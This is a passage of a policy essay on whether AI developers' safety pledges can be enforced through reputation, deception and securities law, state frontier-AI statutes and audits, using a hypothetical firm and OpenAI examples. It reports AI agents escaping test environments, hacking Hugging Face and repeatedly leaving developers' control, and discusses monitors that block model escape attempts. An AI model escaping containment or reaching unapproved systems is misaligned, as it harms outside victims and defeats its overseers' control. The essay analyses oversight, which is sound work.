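This arrangement binds the chief executive because the rule is definite, the board can enforce it, dismissal is a heavy penalty for one person, and the chief executive can't change the rule alone. It doesn't bind Alder, because the board can change the rule. When the company falls four months behind its competitor, the directors stand to lose $180 million in sales, and they can vote on Monday to cut the tests to two weeks and release the model at the end of the month. That vote wouldn't break the charter, so even an auditor who had read every company message would have no breach to report. The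 auditor could report that the board had changed the rule under commercial pressure, which would be worth knowing but isn't a breach.

Alder could close part of this gap by requiring six months' notice of any amendment. The directors could still abolish the tests, but they would have to announce the change before they could profit from it, and run the tests on any model due for release before the notice ran out. This makes the promise binding for six months at a time, provided that someone outside the board can enforce the notice period, since the directors could otherwise agree to ignore it.

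A stronger version would require Alder to get consent for changes from a body that the directors neither appoint nor pay. That body could let Alder replace a bad test with a better one and refuse a change whose only merit was speed. But if its members admire the company or share its fear of falling behind, they may approve whatever the board proposes, and Alder could in practice get out of the commitment again.

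### Whether reputation is enough

Some people think that concern for its reputation can deter a company from breaking a commitment, as a fine would. Huang expressed the idea at the White House: "Safety is how trust is earned." One version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, also relies on reputation. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops some of its work, other developers hear of it and stop related work, and they all resume once they have met certain safety thresholds. In that version pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure keeps the developers to it.

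Reputation deters a breach only if outsiders would learn of it, care about it, and be able to punish the company.

Outsiders struggle to learn of a breach because so much happens inside the company. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. The story did come out, which supports those who rely on reputation to enforce pledges, but it came out after the damage and only because the newspaper obtained the emails. Nobody knows how many warnings at other companies never reached a journalist.

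The Straits Times reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. But respondents give up nothing by expressing worry, and they are not the ones who finance the companies. On the day the story about the warnings appeared, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

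We can't tell from one day's fundraising news whether investors care. They may have agreed on a price before they read the article, or offered less because of it. Basu also reports that Sam Altman put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thought somebody would mind. But investors can mind and still buy if they expect the harm to fall on other people.

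Punishment by customers is the weakest part of the argument. A customer who leaves one developer over a safety failure needs a better one to go to, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed tests in which their models accessed systems they should not have. When several companies weaken the same promise, as four did with their pledges to pause, none of them stands out as the one to avoid. Many of the people at risk are not customers, so they have no business to withdraw. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues for legal liability and regulation partly for this reason. He told NPR that the developers' costs "are borne by the American people".

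The best reply is that skilled researchers are scarce, so a company notices when it loses a few of them. Amodei relies on this when he asks new recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. Even sincere candidates reward companies for the practices that candidates can see. That gives a company a reason to announce an external audit, but much less reason to keep doing the dull parts that no recruit will hear about.

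Reputation also matters less to a company that expects to need it less. A reader of StanislavKrym's post doubted that Amodei would fake a pause, because he would lose trust for very minor gains, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. If a breach gives a company a lasting lead, its customers have nowhere else to go. S then shrinks just as G peaks, whereas a fine fixed in advance stays the same.

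Reputation can still deter breaches, and an auditor can strengthen its effect. Suppose that Alder would lose $600 million in business if outsiders learned of a breach, cared about it and were able to act. Without an auditor, the chance that they learn of it is 40 per cent, as before. Suppose also that, once they learn of it, there is a 60 per cent chance that they care and then a 50 per cent chance that they can act. The expected loss is $72 million, well below the $130 million that Alder gains by skipping its tests. If an auditor finds 95 per cent of breaches and publishes them, the expected loss rises to $171 million. That is more than Alder gains by skipping the tests, so it runs them even though nobody can fine it.

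That result depends on the audit reports being published. Under the White House accord, the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. If the committee keeps the reports private, outsiders learn nothing new, and Alder's expected loss stays at $72 million.

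## Laws that can enforce a company's own words

Courts will rarely make an AI company keep a public pledge, but officials, investors and sometimes customers can sue if the company said something false about itself. Several newer statutes also attach legal duties to the safety frameworks that the largest AI developers publish.

### Deceptive practices

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can bring a case under it. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It notes in the same statement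 that a company can also deceive people by failing to perform services it promised in a contract or warranty.

Suppose Alder states on its website that it tests every model for two months before release, then releases one after two weeks of testing. The FTC could use the dates in Alder's records to show that the statement was false. It would struggle to prove deception if Alder had said only that it puts safety first. If Alder had deleted the statement before the release, it might have avoided liability. Deception law requires a company's statements to match its conduct, so a company can comply by changing its statements.

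Materiality can also be a problem. The FTC generally presumes that claims about safety matter to consumers. But a shop that uses Alder's model to answer emails may not care how Alder guards its unreleased models, and the people those models endanger may never have bought anything from Alder.

The remedy for a first offence is weak. The FTC can order a company to stop, but section 5 alone usually carries no fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's practice of going straight to court for refunds. A company that breaches an FTC order faces fines, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for doing so. These orders come close to a binding commitment because they usually last twenty years and the company can't withdraw from them. But the FTC has to build a case against the company before it can get an order.

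At the White House in September 2026, Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *Scoop: The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials. The FTC would need both to compare what the companies did with what they said.

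State attorneys general can sue under similar state laws, many of which allow fines for a first offence. A coalition of 42 attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

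California brought a case in November that bears more directly on safety pledges. It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked the company for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

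California is suing OpenAI under two laws. To prove a public nuisance, the state must show that OpenAI's conduct endangers the public, which doesn't require a broken promise. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, it must show that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order to make OpenAI stop the risky activities.

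The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum total depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but incidents at other companies wouldn't make OpenAI's statements about its own testing true.

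The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the state's account is right, even an official with subpoena power can spend two months asking a company for its records and still not know how many incidents occurred.

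Private plaintiffs have sued over the same attack. Duball describes a class action that a legal advocacy group and a law firm brought under a California law against unauthorised access to computers. The plaintiffs don't need to show that a promise was broken, because that law concerns the break-in itself.

### Securities law

Investors can sue a company that sells shares to the public for misleading them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the offering documents contained a false or misleading statement of material fact, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, people who trade the shares later can sue over other public statements, but they must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that it caused their loss. Investors who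 win recover money. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, can also seek fines and bar executives from running listed companies.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts usually hold that vague praise ("puffery") is not material. Goldman Sachs, for example, had told investors that its clients' interests always came first. Shareholders sued after regulators accused the bank of hiding a conflict of interest from clients. The case lasted more than a decade and reached the Supreme Court. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a class, largely because the statements were too general to have kept the share price high.

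Most stated values, such as Anthropic's dedication to "steerable, interpretable and safe" AI, would probably fare the same way. A claim that an outside firm tested a particular model before release would be much easier to disprove.

A promise about the future is harder to use in court than a statement about the past. If Alder tells investors that it will pause when its tests fall behind, and then doesn't, the promise was not necessarily false when Alder made it. The investors would have to show that the directors never meant to keep it or knew something that made it misleading, so they would want to see the directors' emails.

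These rules now matter to AI developers because some are preparing to sell shares. OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026, though Altman later put off the sale. Duball cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that models able to act on their own could do more harm. Such warnings give the public useful information about how the company sees its products. They also protect the company, since an investor who was told about a risk can't easily complain of not knowing, but they don't commit the company to do anything about the risk.

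Investors are also an odd choice to enforce a safety promise, because they may profit when the company breaks it. If Alder says it runs two months of tests but skips them and keeps up with Birch, its share price may well rise. Shareholders have no loss to sue over until an accident reveals the skipped tests and the price falls. By then the accident has also hurt people outside the company, but any settlement goes to the shareholders.

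### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

A company may also give an official undertakings, or formal promises, to get the official to allow something or drop a case. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it wanted to reorganise its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Because a nonprofit controlled the business and attorneys general supervise charities, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have tried to block the plan.

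Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization for more than a year before issuing a Statement of No Objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists what Delaware obtained in return, including a requirement that the company put public safety ahead of shareholders' interests.

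California's agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), contains these terms among others:

- On safety and security issues, the company's board must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. It may not consider what shareholders would earn.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
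- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up control.
- Within a year, the nonprofit must have a second director, besides the committee's chair, who does not also sit on the company's board.

This agreement comes closer to a binding commitment than anything the companies signed at the White House. The attorney general can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. But it sets no penalty for a breach, so OpenAI has no definite sum to weigh against what it would gain from one. A judge could order OpenAI to comply and punish it if it disobeyed the order.

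The four terms also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. The last is easy to check because it sets a number and a date. OpenAI met it on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum because the other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards, but it agrees that OpenAI met the requirement.

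The term about considering only the mission concerns the directors' reasons, which are hard to judge from outside. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), written by campaigners who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, gives an example. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a particular test on 27 June, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyberattack tests three days later. These dates don't show whether whoever made the decisions honestly thought the tests were worth the risk or was worried about falling behind a competitor.

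The campaigners do not know whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier escapes, or what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision. They found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff assigned to oversee the company, and the committee's members serve part-time. But its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no pushback. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware, which has the power to demand records, subpoenaed OpenAI in late 2026.

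### Contracts and charters

Anyone who has a contract with a developer can sue if the developer breaks it. They must show a valid agreement and a breach, and can ask for compensation or, less often, a court order requiring the developer to do what it promised. A pledge on a website is rarely a contract, because the public gives nothing in exchange for it. But a large customer could write the same pledge into a purchase agreement.

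Suppose four banks each pay Alder $40 million a year on condition that it tests every new version for two months, and each may leave at once if it doesn't. Alder would then risk losing $160 million by skipping the tests, more than the $130 million it would gain. But if outsiders discover only 40 per cent of breaches, the expected loss is $64 million, and Alder would still skip the tests. An auditor who found 95 per cent of breaches would raise the expected loss to $152 million. The banks would need to care enough about the tests to bargain for them, and most customers probably have other priorities.

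OpenAI's safety committee also gets its power of approval from a contract, which the California agreement requires the nonprofit and the company to sign. If the company ignored the contract, the nonprofit could sue, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also direct the company. That makes the attorney general's right to receive a copy of the contract useful.

A charter gives rights mainly to shareholders. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their shareholders can sue if the directors fail to weigh the public purpose. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. These cases are hard to win because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Members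 of the public can't sue under these provisions, even though the purpose is meant to benefit them.

### Statutes about safety frameworks

Four laws deal directly with the developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
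| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

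According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow the frameworks they publish. A company that breaks its own framework can therefore be fined up to $1 million, a maximum also given in BillTrack50's summary of the law. The attorney general has to show what the framework said and that the company did something else, but does not have to prove that the company misled a customer.

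The law also bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether it is following its framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith (DLA Piper, 2025). If Alder's head of safety says that Alder tested every model, relying on a careful log that missed one, the statement is false but probably lawful. Alder may still owe a fine for failing to test the model if its framework promised the test.

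SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework, but the company must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. Alder can therefore still cut its tests when it falls behind, as long as it publishes its reasons. The statute does require a company to follow its current framework, which deception law doesn't reliably do.

Amendments weakened the bill before it became law. According to the California Assembly's analysis, they added the good-faith exception, narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million.

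The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including ones about losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). But when the attorney general sued OpenAI two months later, the first page of the complaint cited the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law, not SB 53. This may be because the framework OpenAI wrote for SB 53 mostly covers released models, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental ones.

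New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Developers must report a qualifying safety incident within 72 hours, and the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report or makes a false statement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that members of the public cannot sue under the Act. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make rules, so it may be able to clarify a vague duty without waiting for the legislature.

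Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. These rules go further than the White House accord, under which the auditor reports to the company's own board.

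The audit is still only annual, and it will start two years after California's law took effect. Until then, the three states' rules are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this and includes a safety framework. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way.

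Only the European Commission can enforce these rules against developers of general-purpose models. It must show that a developer broke a duty in the Act or refused to cooperate. It can demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer, and order it to restrict a model or take it off the European market.

### What a fine of $1 million can deter

The maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million. A company just large enough to face the act's main duties earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. Alder, which earns $600 million a year when it is level with Birch, earns $1 million in about fifteen hours.

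Alder gains $130 million by skipping its tests, so a fine of $1 million fails the deterrence condition even if Alder is certain to pay it. With fines of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, New York would have to prove 45 violations before Alder paid more than it gained. The earlier version of the Act had maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but even a first fine of $10 million would have been less than a tenth of Alder's gain.

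Small fines can enforce duties that cost little to meet. Suppose Alder would save $500,000 in legal work and lost business by hiding an incident, and the penalty for hiding it is $1 million. Without an auditor, the chance that someone catches and penalises Alder is 0.30, so the expected penalty is $300,000 and Alder hides the incident. With an auditor present all year, the chance is about 0.71 and the expected penalty is about $710,000, so Alder reports it. An annual audit of the kind Illinois requires would raise the chance by less, but might still raise it enough for Alder to report the incident.

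If New York won a case, it would put evidence on the public record that customers, investors and recruits could act on. For a company about to sell shares, this may matter much more than a $1 million fine.

European fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's revenue, so a developer with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. But the gains from a breach also grow with the company, and Alder would owe at most $18 million. Losing access to the European market would hurt Alder more. If a quarter of its sales were in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it $150 million. That is only slightly more than the $130 million it gains from the breach, so the threat of exclusion would deter Alder only if it thought the Commission was almost certain to impose it.

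### Whether companies will promise less

If a company can owe money for breaking its word, its lawyers may advise it to promise as little as possible. OpenAI's documents offer some support for this worry. In May 2026, the company published a "Frontier Governance Framework" to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain finds it narrower and weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which the company has kept.

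In the older document, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of danger in certain areas. OpenAI also says it will work with outsiders to test models and safeguards, and the document covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The new document leaves out the promise to stop and mostly covers models released to others. On outside help, it says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The campaigners note that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the new framework.

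This example covers only one company and comes from its critics. OpenAI kept the older framework in force, and in August it paused some training as Astra approached the critical level. It may have written the new framework narrowly because the laws require less, and nobody knows what it would have published if neither law existed. The new framework also doesn't protect OpenAI completely, because it could still face a deception case over false claims about following the old one. Still, as the objection predicts, the firmer promises are in the document that is harder to enforce.

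Privacy law had a similar problem, because no general US law required websites to have a privacy policy and a company could avoid breaking one by not publishing it. A California law passed in 2003 requires commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a policy and follow it. The policy must list the kinds of information the company collects and the kinds of outsiders who may receive it. Companies could still be vague, for instance by saying they "may" share data with "partners".

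The FTC has also limited how companies can change their privacy policies. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' information, rented it out anyway, and then changed its policy. The FTC objected to the company applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. A safety framework is harder to protect this way, because the public hasn't given the company anything in reliance on it.

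In 1995, Congress changed US securities law to protect company forecasts that came with meaningful warnings, because legislators worried that fear of lawsuits was discouraging companies from publishing them. The protection did not cover forecasts made in a company's first public offering. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could similarly encourage disclosure, since a company that risked a fine for every honest mistake would have a good reason to keep quiet about its tests.

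The best reply to the objection is that a legislature can set the minimum a company must promise. Illinois, for instance, requires a framework to cover how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it secures its models, who governs safety, how it uses third-party evaluations, and the dangers of using models internally.

But a list of subjects does not determine how much the company promises about each. To prevent a weak promise, the law would have to say, for example, that someone outside the company must test each model before release. Legislators can get details wrong, as Anthropic did when it required a safety margin that its tests could not establish. Rules about who must check a model and what the company must disclose are more likely to last than rules that set technical thresholds.

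Even if companies promise less, the public may be better off. One month of tests that Alder can't avoid would give people some protection, which they don't get from two months of tests that Alder abandons when it falls behind. But this depends on the shorter promise being definite. If a framework says only that the company "may" ask outsiders for help, an auditor in Illinois could report full compliance in 2028 even though the company had asked no one.

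## Turning stated values into claims an auditor can test

Most stated values rule out so little that an auditor would struggle to find a breach. Before an audit, somebody has to narrow each value in steps until it is specific enough that the company's records could show a breach.

### From a value to a test

The companies that signed the White House accord have already taken the first step for one value. All of them would presumably agree that their models should not harm outsiders. In the accord this becomes a promise, which Mascellino reports as a duty to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An auditor would have to take it further, perhaps like this:

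| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | The company's models should not harm outsiders |
| Promise | Models will not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways |
| Criterion | During a test, no model connects to a system that is missing from a list the company approved beforehand |
| Evidence | The approved lists, the network's record of connections, and a full list of the tests |
| Test | Compare every connection with the approved list, then attempt some forbidden connections to see whether the network records and blocks them |

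Most of the difficulty is in turning the promise into a criterion, because "unintended" depends on what somebody had in mind. Suppose Alder tells a model to break into a practice network, and the model gets out and breaks into a real company. Alder could say that it intended a break-in, and the victim could reply that nobody intended one at a real company. The auditor can avoid that argument by using the approved list, since Alder's engineers had to write down beforehand which systems the model could touch. Mascellino notes that Anthropic alone has reported four such escapes.

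The criterion covers less than the promise because it leaves out models that customers are using. A model could also stay on approved systems and still misuse them, for example by reading passwords it finds there. The auditor would need further criteria for both cases.

It is also so strict that one forbidden connection in a year would count as a breach, even if Alder cut it off within seconds. If Alder expects to fail now and then, it has a reason to keep poor records. A more forgiving criterion might require Alder to stop any forbidden connection within ten minutes and tell the system's owner within a day. Alder could then report the connection without admitting a breach.

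The evidence also has to be complete. If engineers can run a test without listing it, the auditor may check every recorded connection and find nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance partly to address this. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception. In January 2026, the researchers judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, so an auditor's conclusions would still depend partly on the company's honesty.

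### Whether a control exists, works and is good enough

Alder would try to keep its promise with a control, such as a monitor that blocks connections to systems not on the list. An auditor can ask whether the monitor exists, whether it works in practice, and whether it meets a standard that Alder did not write.

The auditor could confirm in an afternoon that the monitor exists, by finding the software and the engineer in charge of it. Testing whether the monitor works takes longer. A year without reported escapes proves little, because no model may have tried to escape, or the monitor may have missed those that did. So the auditor attempts 200 forbidden connections at unannounced times, and the monitor blocks 190 of them, or 95 per cent, which meets Alder's own standard of 90 per cent.

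Whether 95 per cent is good enough depends on how often models try to get out and how much harm an escaped model could do. If Alder's models make 1,000 attempts a year, about 50 succeed, and one of those might reach a hospital. An outside standard might allow only one attempt in a thousand to succeed. Alder could get close to that by adding another barrier. If it also missed 5 per cent of attempts, but for unrelated reasons, two or three a year would get past both.

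A stricter standard also requires more testing. A monitor that misses one attempt in a hundred would still have about a 13 per cent chance of blocking all 200 of the auditor's attempts. To be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than one in a thousand, the auditor would need to make about 3,000 attempts and have all of them blocked.

Under the accord, the companies decide what is good enough, and under the deadlines Stan lists, they can hire the auditor a month before they have to adopt any minimum standards. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish industry standards and best practices. A shared standard would stop any one company from adopting an unusually low one, though the companies would still write their own rules.

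Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against the law and the industry's best practices. Best practice may be a weak standard in such a young industry. If the best monitor any developer has still misses 5 per cent of attempts, an auditor who finds that Alder uses it can report only that no developer has a better one.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

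A promise with a number in it looks easier to audit. In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of a pledge of computing power, or "compute". Near the top, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged the same share "over the next four years", this time to the wider goal of aligning superintelligence.

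OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. According to these sources, senior staff routinely turned down the team's requests.

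The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Still, all six agreed, which is fairly good evidence that the team got much less than it expected. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge, because one source said nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20 per cent. The team did not know whether it would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

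The differences are large when a company is growing fast. Suppose OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, so a fifth of them could do 20. If the company's total then grows to 1,000 units a year, the same 20 units are only 2 per cent of it, although OpenAI has taken nothing away from the team. The table assumes yearly totals of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 units over four years.

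| Reading of the pledge | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Share of all compute in year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, every year | 20 | 20 | 2% | 80 |
| 5 per cent of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 20 |
| 1 per cent of the 2023 amount for three years, then the rest | 1 | 17 | 1.7% | 20 |
| A fifth of all compute, including new chips | 20 | 200 | 20% | 360 |

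OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", but people could easily take this to mean a fifth of all its compute. In July 2024, five US senators asked whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety", leaving out the words "secured to date" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

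Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would continue to uphold its 20 per cent pledge, which it now described as covering safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI added that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But those teams were to contribute to aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making current models safer. If ordinary safety work on ChatGPT counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI may have met much of the pledge without doing anything new.

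An auditor could have settled most of this with a few kinds of record:

- An inventory of the chips and cloud contracts OpenAI had on 5 July 2023 would give the amount from which to calculate the 20 per cent.
- Planning documents from before the announcement might show which reading OpenAI had in mind.
- The quarterly budgets would show how much compute the company allocated to the team.
- The flex requests and the replies would show how much more the team asked for, who refused and when. Kahn's sources disagreed about the timing. Five said the problems got worse after the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, while another said they had been there from the start.
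- Usage logs would show how much computing each project did, which may differ from its budget.

Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the information auditors should be able to see. The auditor would add up the compute used by every project that counted, and check a sample of those projects for ordinary product work under a new name.

Even with all these records, an auditor in May 2024 might have been unable to report a breach. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, it had until July 2027 to keep its promise. But the auditor could have asked to see OpenAI's plan for the remaining years and reported if there wasn't one.

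OpenAI could have avoided the problem by promising, for example, that every quarter for four years, projects on a published list would receive at least a fifth of the working hours of the chips in its July 2023 inventory. The team or an auditor would then have known by the end of the first quarter whether the company was keeping its word. This promise would also have been harder to keep, which may be one reason companies don't write pledges this way.

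### Values that resist testing

Some stated values can't be turned into claims an auditor can test, such as OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. A model might speed up drug research but put translators out of work, and there is no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. OpenAI has also set no date for the benefits to arrive, so nothing that happens this year could prove that it had failed.

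The Dumfries House Principles, which emerged in December 2026 from talks that King Charles III started, have the same problem. Their signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies' commitments are meant to create "a human-centred approach" to developing and applying AI. A company could claim to take such an approach with almost any product that people use.

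When the company makes a decision in the name of such a value, an auditor can still check who made it, on what evidence, and whether anyone answered the objections. Testimony about OpenAI gives an example of what the auditor might look into. In May 2026, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said under oath that Altman had once wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board.

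This is one person's account of a conversation that an auditor could not replay. But the auditor could ask the lawyers whether they had cleared the model, look for their written advice, and compare the safety board's reviews with the list of models the company had released. These checks would show whether the model skipped the review and whether anyone authorized to waive it had done so. They wouldn't show whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake, which might take private messages to establish.

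An auditor can also check how a company handles employees' objections. Suppose a company promises that someone with the power to delay a release will give a reasoned answer to every written objection before the release. Five employees object to the next one. Two get a reasoned answer in time, one gets an answer a week after the release, and two are told only that the company has "noted" their concerns. The auditor can report that the company kept its promise in two cases out of five. Deciding what counts as a reasoned answer takes some judgment, but far less than deciding whether the release was good for humanity.

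Directors can follow every step of a good procedure and still make a terrible decision. An auditor who has checked only the procedure should therefore report that the company followed it, not that the company lived up to its mission.

### Whether companies will learn to pass the audit

The more precisely a criterion defines a value, the easier it may be for a company to meet the criterion while neglecting the value. Economists know a version of this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

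Suppose that every quarter an auditor tries the same 50 attacks on the filter meant to stop criminals from misusing Alder's model. After a year, the filter blocks all 50 and gets a perfect score in the audit reports, but it blocks only 30 of 50 attacks that Alder's engineers have never seen. This can happen without cheating, because engineers who want a better score will naturally start with the attacks that got through last time. Checks on procedure may be even easier to satisfy, since Alder could answer every objection on time with the same boilerplate reply.

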